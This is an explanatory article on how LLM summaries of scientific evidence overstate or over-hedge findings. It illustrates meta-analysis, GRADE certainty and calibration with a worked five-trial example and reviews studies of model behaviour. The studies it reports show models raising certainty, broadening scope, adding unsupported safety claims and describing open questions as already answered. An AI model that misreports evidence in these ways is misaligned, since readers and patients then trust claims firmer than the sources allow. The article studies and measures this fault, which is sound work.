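# Measuring and correcting AI summaries that overstate mixed evidence

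## What a faithful summary of conflicting studies must convey

Mixed evidence is a set of studies on one question whose results differ in direction, size or reliability. A summary of such studies must include a synthesis, a statement of what they show together, because a list of individual findings leaves the reader to weigh them. Large language models (LLMs) now write these summaries for people who paste in a few papers. Research agents, AI systems that search for sources, read them and write a cited report, do the same across many sources. These summaries often overstate the evidence, which means they draw a conclusion firmer or broader than the studies support. LLMs overgeneralise even from single studies, and research agents' reports show a related fault called smoothing, in which the conclusion is stronger than the sources together allow. Other summaries over-hedge, which means they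 withhold a conclusion that the evidence supports.

Measuring either fault requires a standard for what a body of evidence supports, and medicine has a detailed one. Cochrane, an international organisation, publishes systematic reviews, which find and assess all the studies on a question using a method fixed in advance. Its Handbook sets out the statistics for combining results. To rate how far those results can be trusted, Cochrane uses a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Over 100 organisations have adopted GRADE, according to Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024) in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*.

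A summary of mixed evidence must get four things right: direction (whether the treatment helps, harms or makes no difference), size (how much difference it makes), scope (the people, conditions and period to which the result applies) and certainty (how far the evidence deserves trust). Schünemann and colleagues reproduce a table on probiotics for children taking antibiotics. Among 1,474 children under five, in seven studies, probiotics cut the rate of diarrhoea from 22.3% to 8.9%, and the reviewers rated the certainty as moderate. Among 624 older children, in four studies, the rate fell from 11.2% to 9%, but the data were also compatible with an increase, and the reviewers rated the certainty as low. The sentence "Probiotics prevent diarrhoea in children on antibiotics" gets the direction right for the younger group, but it applies the better result to both age groups and leaves out the size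 and certainty.

### Counting trials and weighing them

Suppose five randomised trials compare a drug with a placebo in adults with a chronic disease, and the outcome is admission to hospital within a year. Each trial yields a risk ratio, which is the risk of admission with the drug divided by the risk with the placebo. Statisticians work with the logarithm of this ratio, which is negative when the drug helps. The standard error measures how much the estimated logarithm typically varies by chance, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate.

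| Trial | Log risk ratio | Standard error | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Weight, fixed effect | Weight, random effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (small) | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.67 (0.45 to 0.99) | 7% | 13% |
| B (small) | −0.30 | 0.15 | 0.74 (0.55 to 0.99) | 12% | 18% |
| C (small) | −0.35 | 0.15 | 0.70 (0.53 to 0.95) | 12% | 18% |
| D (large) | 0.05 | 0.08 | 1.05 (0.90 to 1.23) | 42% | 26% |
| E (large) | 0.02 | 0.10 | 1.02 (0.84 to 1.24) | 27% | 24% |

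Trials A, B and C show statistically significant effects, since their intervals exclude a ratio of 1. Trials D and E show no effect. By majority vote, the drug works.

In Cochrane's guidance, *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, McKenzie and Brennan (2024) call this method, vote counting by statistical significance, unacceptable because it ignores the size of both the effects and the studies. They worry mostly that it misses real effects. Two trials can produce identical estimates, yet only the larger reaches significance and counts as a benefit. They also cite Hedges and Vevea's result that, as studies accumulate, the method's power to detect a real effect tends to zero unless the studies are large and the effect is at least moderate. In the five-trial example, ignoring size leads to the opposite mistake of overstating the evidence of benefit, because three small trials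 only just reached significance.

McKenzie and Brennan also point out that reviewers often count votes without noticing, in phrases such as "most studies found". They accept counting only the direction of each effect when the studies report nothing better. Here, three of the five effects favour the drug, and a fair coin gives three or more heads in five tosses half the time. The 95% interval for the share of effects favouring the drug runs from 23% to 88%.

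Meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of several results into one estimate, uses the information that a vote discards. Most methods are variations on a weighted average, as Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*:

pooled estimate = Σ(Yᵢ × Wᵢ) / ΣWᵢ, with Wᵢ = 1 / SEᵢ²

Yᵢ is the estimate from trial i and SEᵢ is its standard error. Trial D has a weight of 1/0.08², or about 156, against 25 for trial A. The five weights add up to 370 and the weighted estimates to −29.1, so the pooled log risk ratio is −0.079, which converts to a risk ratio of 0.92. Its standard error is 1/√370, or 0.052, and the 95% interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.83 to 1.02. The pooled reduction in risk is 8%, compared with an apparent reduction of about 30% in the small trials, and the interval includes a risk ratio of 1, which means no effect.

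### When the trials disagree by more than chance

The interval just given comes from a fixed-effect analysis, which assumes that all five trials estimate the same underlying effect. Statistical heterogeneity is variation between results beyond what chance would produce. To measure it, one squares each trial's distance from the pooled estimate, multiplies by the trial's weight and adds up the results. Chance alone would give a total of about 4 here, the number of trials minus one, but the actual total is 11.6. I², the percentage of the variability that comes from heterogeneity rather than chance, is therefore (11.6 − 4)/11.6, or about 65%. By the rough guide in Deeks and colleagues, an I² between 50% and 90% may represent substantial heterogeneity, though they warn against fixed thresholds and note that I² is very uncertain when there are few studies.

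A random-effects analysis assumes that the true effects vary around an average rather than being the same in every trial. It estimates the variance of those effects (τ², about 0.029 here by the simplest method) and adds it to each trial's own variance, which makes the weights more equal. The three small trials' share of the total weight rises from 31% to about half, the risk ratio moves to 0.86, and the interval widens to 0.71 to 1.04. Even this interval is probably too narrow because there are so few trials. Deeks and colleagues describe an adjustment, by Hartung and Knapp and by Sidik and Jonkman, that allows for the uncertainty in τ². Applied to the five trials, it gives an interval of 0.66 to 1.12.

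These intervals all describe the average effect and do not show how much the effect varies from one setting to another. Deeks and colleagues recommend showing that variation with a prediction interval, which is the pooled estimate plus or minus t × √(τ² + SE²). The value of t comes from a standard statistical table and is 2.78 for five trials. In the example, the interval runs from 0.50 to 1.47, or from a halving of admissions to an increase of nearly half. They encourage using a prediction interval when there are about five or more studies and the results do not differ systematically between small and large studies.

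Pooled on their own, the three small trials yield 0.71 (0.59 to 0.85), while the two large ones yield 1.04 (0.92 to 1.17). The small trials may have enrolled patients whom the drug does help. Or other small trials may have found nothing and stayed unpublished, in which case the random-effects estimate is the worse of the two pooled estimates, because it gives the biased results more weight. Deeks and colleagues suggest that when results depend on study size, reviewers might report both analyses or neither, or test what happens when they leave the small studies out. The shift from 0.92 to 0.86 is therefore not extra evidence for the drug, and a summary that quotes only 0.86 presents an open question as settled.

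A reader who sees only a pooled result may not even be able to tell whether the trials agreed. *Core GRADE 3* (Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues, 2025) compares two invented groups of four trials each. In the first, the risk ratios all lie between 0.71 and 0.76, and the pooled result is 0.73. In the second, two trials show the risk more than halved (0.44 and 0.45) and two show it raised (1.25 and 1.17), yet the pooled result is 0.74, with an almost identical interval. I² is 0% in the first group and 93% in the second.

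### Grading the certainty of evidence

Certainty of evidence, as Schünemann and colleagues define it, is how confident reviewers can be that the estimated effect lies near the true value they want to know. GRADE has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Randomised trials start at high. Non-randomised studies usually start at low, because the groups they compare may differ in other ways. Reviewers then look for five problems and usually take off one level for each, or two where the problem is very serious:

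- risk of bias, meaning flaws in how researchers ran the studies, such as a failure to conceal who received which treatment;
- inconsistency, which is heterogeneity that nobody can explain;
- indirectness, where the studies cover different people, treatments or outcomes from those in the question;
- imprecision, which shows as wide intervals;
- publication bias, the tendency of unwelcome results to stay unpublished.

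The grading accounts for scope under "indirectness." If most trials of a heart treatment enrolled people with diabetes, those trials are only indirect evidence about heart patients in general, and a summary that drops the word "diabetes" overstates the certainty of the evidence.

A certainty rating always applies to a particular claim. Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 2*, ask reviewers to decide first whether they are rating the claim that any effect exists or the claim that the effect is big enough to matter to patients. Their example is a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, which found 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a confidence interval from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. That result is precise enough to show that the treatment saves some lives, but not that it saves at least 10 per 1,000, so a reviewer who had set 10 as the smallest important difference would lower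 the rating by one level.

The same choice determines how much disagreement between studies matters. Guyatt and colleagues discuss 13 trials of an injected painkiller after knee replacement, with an I² of 95%. Twelve of the 13 favour the injection, so they see no reason to mark the evidence down when the question is whether it relieves pain at all. When the question is whether the relief reaches 10 points on a 100-point scale, eight trials reach that threshold and five fall short, so they mark the evidence down one level. Calling these trials "conflicting" would be over-hedging about whether the injection relieves pain, but fair about how much relief it gives.

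The five-trial example can be rated on whether the drug reduces admissions at all, assuming that every trial was well run and enrolled the right patients. The evidence starts at high certainty. It loses one level for imprecision, because the pooled interval includes no effect, and another for inconsistency, because the estimates fall on both sides of no effect, their intervals overlap only a little and nobody has an explanation. This leaves it at low. A reviewer who suspected unpublished small trials could lower it to very low, a level at which, according to Cochrane Kidney and Transplant (2017), the research "does not provide a reliable indication of the likely effect". Another might object that disagreement between the trials helps widen the random-effects interval, so the two deductions partly count the same problem. Reviewers who use GRADE still have to make such judgements, but the system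 makes them visible.

Each level of certainty has its own wording. According to Guyatt and colleagues, a treatment "improves" an outcome when certainty is high, "likely improves" it when certainty is moderate, and "may improve" it when certainty is low. When certainty is very low, the reviewers write that they are very uncertain. A summariser who changes "may improve" to "improves" therefore raises the stated certainty by two levels. *Informative statements to communicate the findings of systematic reviews of interventions* traces these statements to a 2010 list based on user testing, interviews and a randomised trial, mainly with consumers. A working group later expanded the list through workshops and a survey.

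### Three summaries of the five trials

Patients also need the size of the effect in absolute terms, which depends on how common the outcome is. If 100 in every 1,000 patients would enter hospital within a year without the drug, the fixed-effect estimate means 8 fewer admissions per 1,000 (from 17 fewer to 2 more), and the random-effects estimate means 14 fewer (from 29 fewer to 4 more).

An overstated summary might read:

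> Most trials show that the drug cuts hospital admissions by about 30% in people with the disease.

The direction of effect in the sentence is defensible because both pooled estimates lean towards benefit, but the size it gives comes only from the small trials. The sentence also extends the finding from adults over a one-year period to everyone with the disease at any time, and it uses "show", a verb suited to high-certainty evidence. "Most trials" is literally accurate if it means three out of five, which helps make the sentence persuasive.

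An over-hedged summary of the same results:

> Trials of the drug have produced conflicting results, and no conclusion is possible without more research.

Its first half is true, but the trials do permit some conclusions. The estimates lean towards a small benefit, and the two largest trials make a large benefit unlikely for patients like those they enrolled. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe could use both facts.

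A faithful summary could run as follows:

> In adults treated for one year, the drug may slightly reduce hospital admissions, by roughly 8 to 14 per 1,000 patients depending on the pooling method. However, the evidence has low certainty and is also compatible with no effect. Three small trials found a benefit but the two largest did not, and the reason for the difference is unknown.

A faithful summary can fit in one sentence. For example, "The drug may slightly reduce admissions in adults over a year, but the largest trials found no benefit" conveys the direction, rough size and scope of the effect, and the low certainty of the evidence. It leaves out numbers that some readers want, but nothing in it would mislead them.

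### Calibration, and two kinds of uncertainty

Much of the work on correcting overconfident models relies on calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the statements prove right. If a model attaches "80% sure" to a hundred claims and is well calibrated, about eighty of them are true. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the claims into groups with similar stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the groups:

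ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of claims in group m and N is the total number of claims. Suppose a model makes 100 claims. It gives 50 of them a confidence of 90%, and 40 of those (80%) are true. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 60%, and 25 of those (50%) are true. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.10 in each group, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10.

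Suppose another model makes the same 100 claims, 65 of which are true, and assigns 65% confidence to every one. All the claims fall into one group, where confidence equals accuracy, so the ECE is zero. But readers can't use that confidence to tell which claims are more likely to be true. The model with the worse ECE at least separates claims that are true 80% of the time from claims that are true half the time. ECE therefore needs a companion measure that rewards telling true claims from false ones, such as the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false). Lower scores are better. The model with two levels of confidence scores 0.215 and the constant one 0.228, which reverses their ranking by ECE.

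Calculating ECE also requires knowing which claims are true, which may not yet be known when the evidence is mixed. In that case, a tester can compare the model's wording with the strength of the evidence, for example by checking whether its verbs become firmer as the GRADE rating rises.

"Uncertainty" can mean the model's doubt about whether its own sentence is true or the doubt that the evidence warrants about a treatment's effect, and the two need different tests. Schünemann and colleagues give the example of a review of compression stockings on long flights, which found with high certainty that stockings cut the risk of symptomless blood clots by about 90%, based on nine studies with 2,637 participants. An LLM that recalls this review imperfectly might be only 60% confident in the finding. If it therefore writes that stockings "may" reduce clots, a reader used to GRADE's wording will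 wrongly conclude that the research is weak.

A model can also rightly assign high confidence to a sentence about poor evidence. Given the five trials, it can assign 99% probability to "the trials disagree" and to "three of the five trials found a statistically significant benefit". Both sentences are true, and a model that wrote only such sentences would have an ECE close to zero. But its readers would not learn that the pooled estimate leans towards a small benefit, or that the large trials found none.

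## Overgeneralised summaries of single studies

An LLM can overstate the evidence by misreporting a single study, even when it has no conflicting results to weigh. In the main test of this, *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries from ten LLMs and checked whether each drew a broader conclusion than the text it summarised.

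Most of the summaries (4,300) were of abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee took the 25 most recent research abstracts as of December 2023 from each of eight leading journals, four medical and four covering science more widely. The other 600 summaries were of 100 full-length medical articles. For each of those articles, the researchers also had an expert's summary from NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors, to compare with the models' summaries. The project started in January 2024 with four of the models, and the researchers tested the other six in March 2025.

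Two coders read the result claims in every text and marked the text as "generalised" if it contained a generic, a result in the present tense, or a recommendation for action. A generic is a present-tense claim about a whole category with no quantifier such as "many" or "75%", for example "parental warmth is protective". Tense matters because the past tense ties a result to the people studied. A summary counted as overgeneralised if it had any of the three features and its source had none. A third coder, who did not know where the texts came from, checked 100 of them. Agreement was good, with a kappa between 0.79 and 0.95 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

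In one trial, the diabetes drug dulaglutide "was superior to placebo in improving glycaemic control through 26 weeks" among young people with type 2 diabetes. The abstract's conclusion also gave the doses and the patients' other treatments, and noted that the drug had no effect on body mass index. In LLaMA 3.3's summary, dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary omits the period, the doses and the comparison with placebo, and adds a claim of safety that the original conclusion did not make.

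### Differences between models

The six later models summarised only the 100 medical abstracts, so the fairest comparison between models uses only those abstracts. Twenty of them were already generalised. The table gives each model's net increase, which is its number of generalised summaries minus those 20.

| Model | Tested | Plain request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
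| GPT-3.5 Turbo | first round | 14 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | first round | 30 | 36 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | first round | 31 | not tested |
| Claude 2 | first round | −1 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | March 2025 | 45 | 60 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | March 2025 | 21 | not tested |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | March 2025 | 69 | 73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | March 2025 | 11 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 20 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | March 2025 | 26 | 67 |

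The study's headline range of 26% to 73% covers DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 across all prompts. It shows how far the rate of generalised summaries exceeded the rate of generalised abstracts, so the raw rates are higher. At the top of the range, 93 of LLaMA 3.3's 100 summaries were generalised. The later models made the opposite error, narrowing a broad claim, in at most 7 of every 100 summaries. There was much less room to overgeneralise the science abstracts, since 88 of those 100 were already generalised.

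Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tend to do worse, but ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 account for nearly all of the rise on the plain request. The average excess rose from 18.5 in the first round to 32 in the second, or to 19.5 without those two models. DeepSeek did slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo on the plain request, but much worse when prompted to work step by step (an excess of 48 against 30) or to avoid inaccuracies (67 against 36). None of the three Claude models differed significantly from the abstracts, although their excess also grew with each version. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that training on human ratings favours confident, widely applicable answers, but they did not test this.

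On the full-length articles, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the LLMs as for the expert summaries (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as "nearly five times more likely", and Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* uses almost the same words, but this wording treats a ratio of odds as a ratio of probabilities. If experts generalised in 40 of 100 summaries, odds 4.85 times as high would mean that LLMs did so in about 76, which is less than double. The figure also averages over very different systems. Compared with the same expert summaries, the odds ratio was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo through its API and about 29 for DeepSeek.

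### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated this test in full on the models of 2026. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch describes using the study's three prompts to have ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarise the study itself. The same generalisations did not reliably appear. Grawitch calls the check anecdotal, and summaries of a single article are weak evidence of how often models overgeneralise.

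The most closely related large study measures certainty instead of scope. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had LLMs paraphrase 397 single-sentence scientific findings or rewrite them as news. A second LLM then compared each pair of sentences, without being told which was the original, and picked the one that sounded more certain. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the average view of human annotators, compared with 0.34 for a typical annotator, though the annotators often disagreed with one another. Paraphrasing alone changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of the findings, depending on the model.

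Most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. When rewriting findings as news, Gemini 3.5 Flash raised certainty in 50% of cases and lowered it in 20%, and Claude Opus 4.7 raised it in 32% and lowered it in 24%. The largest GPT model, GPT-5.4, did the reverse, raising it in 15% and lowering it in 31%. The bias was stronger on whole abstracts, where five models raised certainty between 3 and 11 times as often as they lowered it. That result is less reliable because Belem and colleagues had not validated the judging method against human readers for longer texts.

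Zyskind (2026) found another kind of overstatement in still more recent models. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, he asked LLMs whether particular research questions had already been studied. Forty of the questions came from newly accepted conference papers and had been open until those papers appeared. In 43 cases the models described an earlier paper as answering nearly all of a question, and an independent check found 34 of those descriptions wrong. When the models checked the papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34. They could evidently recognise what the papers covered, but overstated it when writing their answers.

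Zyskind also compared models' written answers with their yes-or-no judgements on the same questions. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately but had a larger gap between judgement and written answer (correlation 0.81 between capability and gap). This gives some support to the worry about newer models, although it concerns how much of a question a paper covers rather than how far its findings generalise.

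### Prompts, temperature and benchmarks

In Peters and Chin-Yee's test, the models' odds of producing a generalised conclusion were 1.9 times higher when told not to introduce any inaccuracies than when given a plain request (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The p-value of 0.020 was just below the threshold of 0.025 that the researchers had set to allow for multiple tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception and improved. Telling the models to take a deep breath and work step by step made no significant difference. The researchers compare the effect of the accuracy instruction to people thinking of a pink elephant because someone told them not to, but this is a guess, and they tried only one wording of it.

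Belem and colleagues got better results with a more specific instruction, which told models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the certainty of the original. Together, these three requirements cut the share of paraphrases with altered certainty from 50.6% to 40.1%, and the share of news rewrites from 64.3% to 41.9%. The requirement about certainty also made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common. This removes most of the bias across many sentences, but someone reading a single summary still has about a 40% chance of getting the wrong level of certainty.

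The evidence on temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choice, conflicts. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7, the largest improvement of anything they tried. They tested 400 summaries at temperature 0. Belem and colleagues found that temperature 0 made changes in certainty 9% to 20% more common in every model, and that most of the additional changes increased certainty. The two teams used different models, texts and measures, so both may be right. But a user who lowers the temperature to keep a summary within its source's scope may also get firmer wording. Most chat sites do not offer the setting.

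Models judge papers better when they check them one at a time, and Zyskind's remedy uses this. He built each answer from a template that stated the model's separate verdict first and then what the closest paper left unanswered. GPT-6 Astra plainly reported that a question was open in 8% of its ordinary answers and 95% of those built from the template. Telling models to state their verdict first helped much less, raising the average across six systems from 52% to 63%, because the later description of earlier papers still made the question sound partly answered.

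Peters and Chin-Yee also propose two remedies that they did not test. Developers could score new models on the three kinds of generalisation, or add a hidden instruction to report results in the past tense. The instruction would lower the score almost by definition, but it would not necessarily restore a missing dose or follow-up period. A developer who used both remedies might therefore see better benchmark results with little benefit to readers.

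### When a generic sentence is fair

Grawitch mainly objects to judging summaries against abstracts in elite medical journals, because these are about the most cautious prose that scientists write and people read summaries partly to learn what a result means. On this view, moving from "participants reported lower anxiety" to "the intervention reduces anxiety" may be ordinary inference, which the study cannot distinguish from exaggeration.

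In one of its examples, an abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of a certain kind of irregular heartbeat, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" such heartbeats. The change of tense would mislead few readers. GRADE's wording for weak evidence, "may improve", is also in the present tense, and the coders made no exception for claims containing "may", so the faithful summary of the five-trial example would count as generalised. A measure built for single studies therefore cannot be applied unchanged to syntheses, which are meant to generalise from several studies.

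Peters and Chin-Yee accept that generics are often warranted and useful, and they did not judge whether the broader claims were true. But they argue that someone who asks only for a summary should get one with the same scope as the original. Peters told Live Science that generalisation "can seem benign, or even helpful", until one notices that the meaning has changed (*AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*). Generics are also risky because scientists and laypeople interpret them differently, according to *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025).

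The expert summaries are a better answer to Grawitch because they did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalised. A useful summary can therefore keep to its source's scope, at least when experts write it for other doctors. A summary for the public might reasonably generalise more, but the dulaglutide sentence would be a poor summary for either audience.

### How overstatement reaches a synthesis

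All of these tests compare a summary with its source, so a summary that repeats an abstract's exaggeration passes. This matters because paywalls and copyright often leave an LLM with only the abstract. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, examined whether abstracts state results more strongly than the full papers do. He gave the full text of articles from eight journals to GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, and asked it to rate from 1 to 10 how strongly the authors claimed their main result in the abstract, discussion and conclusion. About 14,000 articles had all three sections.

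In six of the journals, covering fields such as healthcare, chemistry, electronics and agronomy, the model rated the claim as weakest in the discussion. In the humanities and social science journals, the sections scored about the same, though only 193 humanities articles qualified. On this measure, discussions were the more cautious section, although Grawitch expects authors to stretch their findings there. The evidence comes from only one model and one publisher, MDPI. The model was given each article in full, so Thelwall did not observe what it would write from an abstract alone. He did not compare its ratings with human ones, reasoning that the LLM's reading is the one passed on to users.

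In medicine, reporting that makes a treatment look better than the results justify is called spin. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found spin in about 60% of abstracts of trials whose main result was not statistically significant. Yun, Zhang and colleagues gave 22 LLMs 30 such abstracts with spin, all from cancer trials, along with versions that researchers had rewritten to remove it, and asked how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 to 10. Spin raised the models' scores by 3.38 points on average, compared with 0.71 for human experts in an earlier study. Spin also carried over into the models' plain-language summaries, as judged by three of the LLMs.

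In the five-trial example, the two large trials found no effect. If each of their abstracts has a 60% chance of containing spin, independently of the other, the chance that at least one does is 84%. An LLM that works from the concluding sentences could then count four or five favourable trials instead of three, and could miss the disagreement altogether. Adding more studies would not help, because errors mostly in one direction do not cancel out. An LLM that extracts and pools the risk ratios is less likely to be misled, if the abstracts give numbers for the main outcome.

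The papers being summarised may also contain less hedging than they used to. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedging in machine-learning abstracts fell by 22.8% after LLMs came into use, while assertive wording stayed level. The timing is consistent with LLM-assisted writing removing hedges, but does not prove that it caused the drop. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts in AI evaluation papers extend a finding about particular models to AI in general. A summary that repeated such a claim word for word could still mislead readers about what the researchers tested.

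Yun and colleagues found that asking each model to decide whether an abstract contained spin before rating the treatment cut the average effect of spin from 3.38 points to 1.14. The prompt helped less on a larger set of 150 abstracts from other medical specialties, for which GPT-4o had written the versions without spin.

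## Testing whether a summary changes when its sources change

A tester can check a summary of one study for overstatement by comparing its conclusion with the study's own. This does not work for a summary of several studies, because no single source states what they show together. DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, instead calculated what a summary should convey, and altered the sources to see whether the summary changed with them. As far as they knew, they were the first to test summarisation models this way.

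### A hidden value in each source

Suppose every source has a value z on the question of interest, such as how much a critic liked a film or how well a drug worked in a trial. The value is hidden in the sense that a summariser has to infer it from the text. A correct summary conveys an aggregate of these values, G(Z), which DeYoung and colleagues take to be a weighted mean:

G(Z) = (1/n) × Σ αⱼzⱼ

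Here n is the number of sources and αⱼ is the weight of source j. A separate program, the measurement model, reads the finished summary and estimates the value its wording conveys. The test checks whether this estimate matches G(Z).

In the five-trial example, z is the log risk ratio. If every trial has a weight of 1, G(Z) is −0.196, which is an 18% reduction in admissions. Weighting by precision gives trials A to E weights of 0.34, 0.60, 0.60, 2.11 and 1.35, and G(Z) then equals the fixed-effect estimate of −0.079, an 8% reduction. A summary that reported an 18% reduction would pass the test with equal weights but fail it with precision weights, which are the proper ones, so the tester has to get the weights right first.

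The formula also predicts how removing a source should change a summary. Removing small trial A moves the pooled risk ratio only from 0.92 to 0.95, so the wording should hardly change. Removing large trial D instead lowers the ratio to 0.84, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 0.96, so a faithful summary would report a clearer benefit.

### Film reviews and medical reviews

DeYoung and colleagues used two sets of data. The first covers 9,095 films on the website Rotten Tomatoes, with about 244,000 critics' reviews. The site's staff write a short consensus for each film. As the target, the researchers used the site's "Tomatometer", the percentage of reviews that were positive. They measured the sentiment of summaries with BERT, a small language model trained on phrases from film reviews that people had scored for sentiment. Its estimates for the staff's own summaries typically missed the Tomatometer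 by about 15 points out of 100.

The second set contains about 2,600 Cochrane reviews covering 16,500 clinical trials. The target for this set was cruder, since it recorded only whether each review's meta-analysis found a statistically significant effect. An existing program called RobotReviewer classified each summary as reporting a significant effect or not.

The researchers tested 15 systems on the films and 14 on the medical reviews. Most were small summarisation models that they trained on the same data. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 received only instructions and one worked example.

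### Agreement, order and composition

The first test is whether summaries agree with the aggregate. For films, the main score is R², the share of variation in Tomatometer scores that the summaries' measured sentiment accounts for. A perfect score is 1.

| Summaries by | R², original reviews | R², altered mix of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.808 | 0.457 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.611 | 0.551 |
| PRIMERA | 0.608 | 0.572 |
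| Pegasus | 0.530 | 0.499 |
| Rotten Tomatoes staff | 0.697 | not tested |

GPT-4 scored higher than the human writers on the original reviews, and every other system scored lower. But GPT-4's summaries averaged 133 tokens (words or parts of words) against 31 for the human writers', so the measurement model had more text to judge. The measurement model also makes errors, which lower the human writers' score of 0.697.

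The second test shuffles the sources. The order of a film's reviews does not change what critics think of it, so the summary's verdict should stay the same. DeYoung and colleagues summarised each set of reviews in 100 random orders, or ten for GPT-4 to save money. The sentiment of the film summaries varied widely across orders. For the medical reviews, they counted how often the summaries gave a "significant" verdict across orders. Many systems reversed their conclusion in some orders, though GPT-4 did so less than most.

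The third test changes the mix of sources to catch problems such as a system that writes the same enthusiastic sentence about every film, which would pass the previous test perfectly. For films with mixed reviews, the researchers deleted 10% of the positive reviews, then 20%, and so on up to all of them, and then did the same with the negative ones. Across films, the sentiment of human summaries rises and falls one for one with that of the reviews. The models' summaries changed too little. They tended to jump between low and high sentiment, and only after a large change in the reviews. When half the critics like a film, such a summary reads as clearly positive or clearly negative, which overstates mixed evidence.

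GPT-4 fell from first place to ninth on the altered reviews. It may have drawn on opinions of well-known films from its training data, which would help with the original reviews and hurt once the reviews no longer matched the films' reputations. DeYoung and colleagues suggest this but did not test it. The drop could also reflect the different selections of films in the two columns, although the other systems in the table lost much less.

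The medical version used 139 reviews with conflicting trials. The researchers ranked the trials in each review by weighted effect and removed enough from one end to change the meta-analysis result from significant to not significant, or vice versa. They then checked whether the new summary matched the new result. GPT-4's summaries matched in 53% of cases, compared with 64% for the original reviews.

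Statistical significance is an awkward target for this test. In the five-trial example, removing trial D makes the pooled result significant, but the upper end of the interval only moves from 1.02 to 0.96. Going from "may slightly reduce" to "likely reduces" might be the right response, and a two-category classifier could easily miss that change in wording. DeYoung and colleagues accept that a model's summary may reflect the change as greater uncertainty, but they still count the summary as wrong because the finding has changed.

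### A weak measure of medical summaries

RobotReviewer's classification of the human-written Cochrane summaries matched the meta-analysis 68.6% of the time. DeYoung and colleagues ran the tests on their development set of 360 reviews, of which only 31.4% had a significant effect. A program that always answered "no significant effect" would therefore have matched just as often. This makes RobotReviewer's agreement with the meta-analysis weaker evidence than the 68.6% suggests, though the paper calls it a "reasonable (if weak) measure".

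The other score they report, macro-averaged F1, is harder to game because it gives equal weight to the significant and non-significant reviews. The constant answer would get about 0.41, while the human summaries got 0.577 and GPT-4 got 0.628. GPT-4 did better than the human reviewers on F1 but worse on accuracy (64.0% against 68.6%).

DeYoung and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 scored well because it opened with strong, direct statements about whether the treatment worked. Such statements are easier to classify, so the measure may give higher scores to the firm wording that a test for overstatement should penalise. In one of their examples, a Cochrane review of ibuprofen for children's migraine found low-quality evidence that the drug "appears to improve pain freedom". RobotReviewer classified this cautious sentence as reporting no significant difference, although the review's meta-analysis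 was significant.

### Selecting a summary or abstaining

The proposed remedy is to generate several different candidates with the unmodified summarising model, assess each with the measurement model, and keep the one closest to the expected aggregate. For most models, DeYoung and colleagues produced five candidates with diverse beam search, which builds them in parallel and penalises each for resembling the others. For GPT-4, they ran the prompt five times.

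For films, a second program estimated the target by counting positive reviews. Using this estimate to select among candidate summaries raised R² from 0.608 to 0.749 for PRIMERA, a model designed to summarise several documents, but only from 0.808 to 0.814 for GPT-4. When the researchers selected with the true Tomatometer score instead, GPT-4 reached 0.914, so it had written better candidates that they missed when using the estimate.

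Part of these gains comes from the design, because the same model chose and scored the summaries. As a check, two of the researchers compared 100 pairs of PRIMERA summaries without knowing which method had produced each one. They significantly preferred the selected summaries for sentiment, but they had drawn the pairs from the 20% of films with the largest measured difference.

A summary chosen for one property can also have other faults. For the comedy *You Don't Mess with the Zohan*, the target was 37% and the five candidates scored between 24% and 43%. The closest candidate scored 41%, but it ends with the stray words "The script".

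For medical reviews, the system used RobotReviewer to decide whether each trial had found a significant effect, then took a majority vote of the trials. It returned the most probable candidate summary that agreed with the vote. If none agreed, it returned no summary, so the scores after selection cover only the reviews for which it returned one.

| Model | Accuracy before and after | F1 before and after | Abstained |
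|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Base | 68.3%, 72.3% | 0.538, 0.660 | 35.8% |
| PRIMERA | 64.4%, 66.3% | 0.526, 0.617 | 28.3% |
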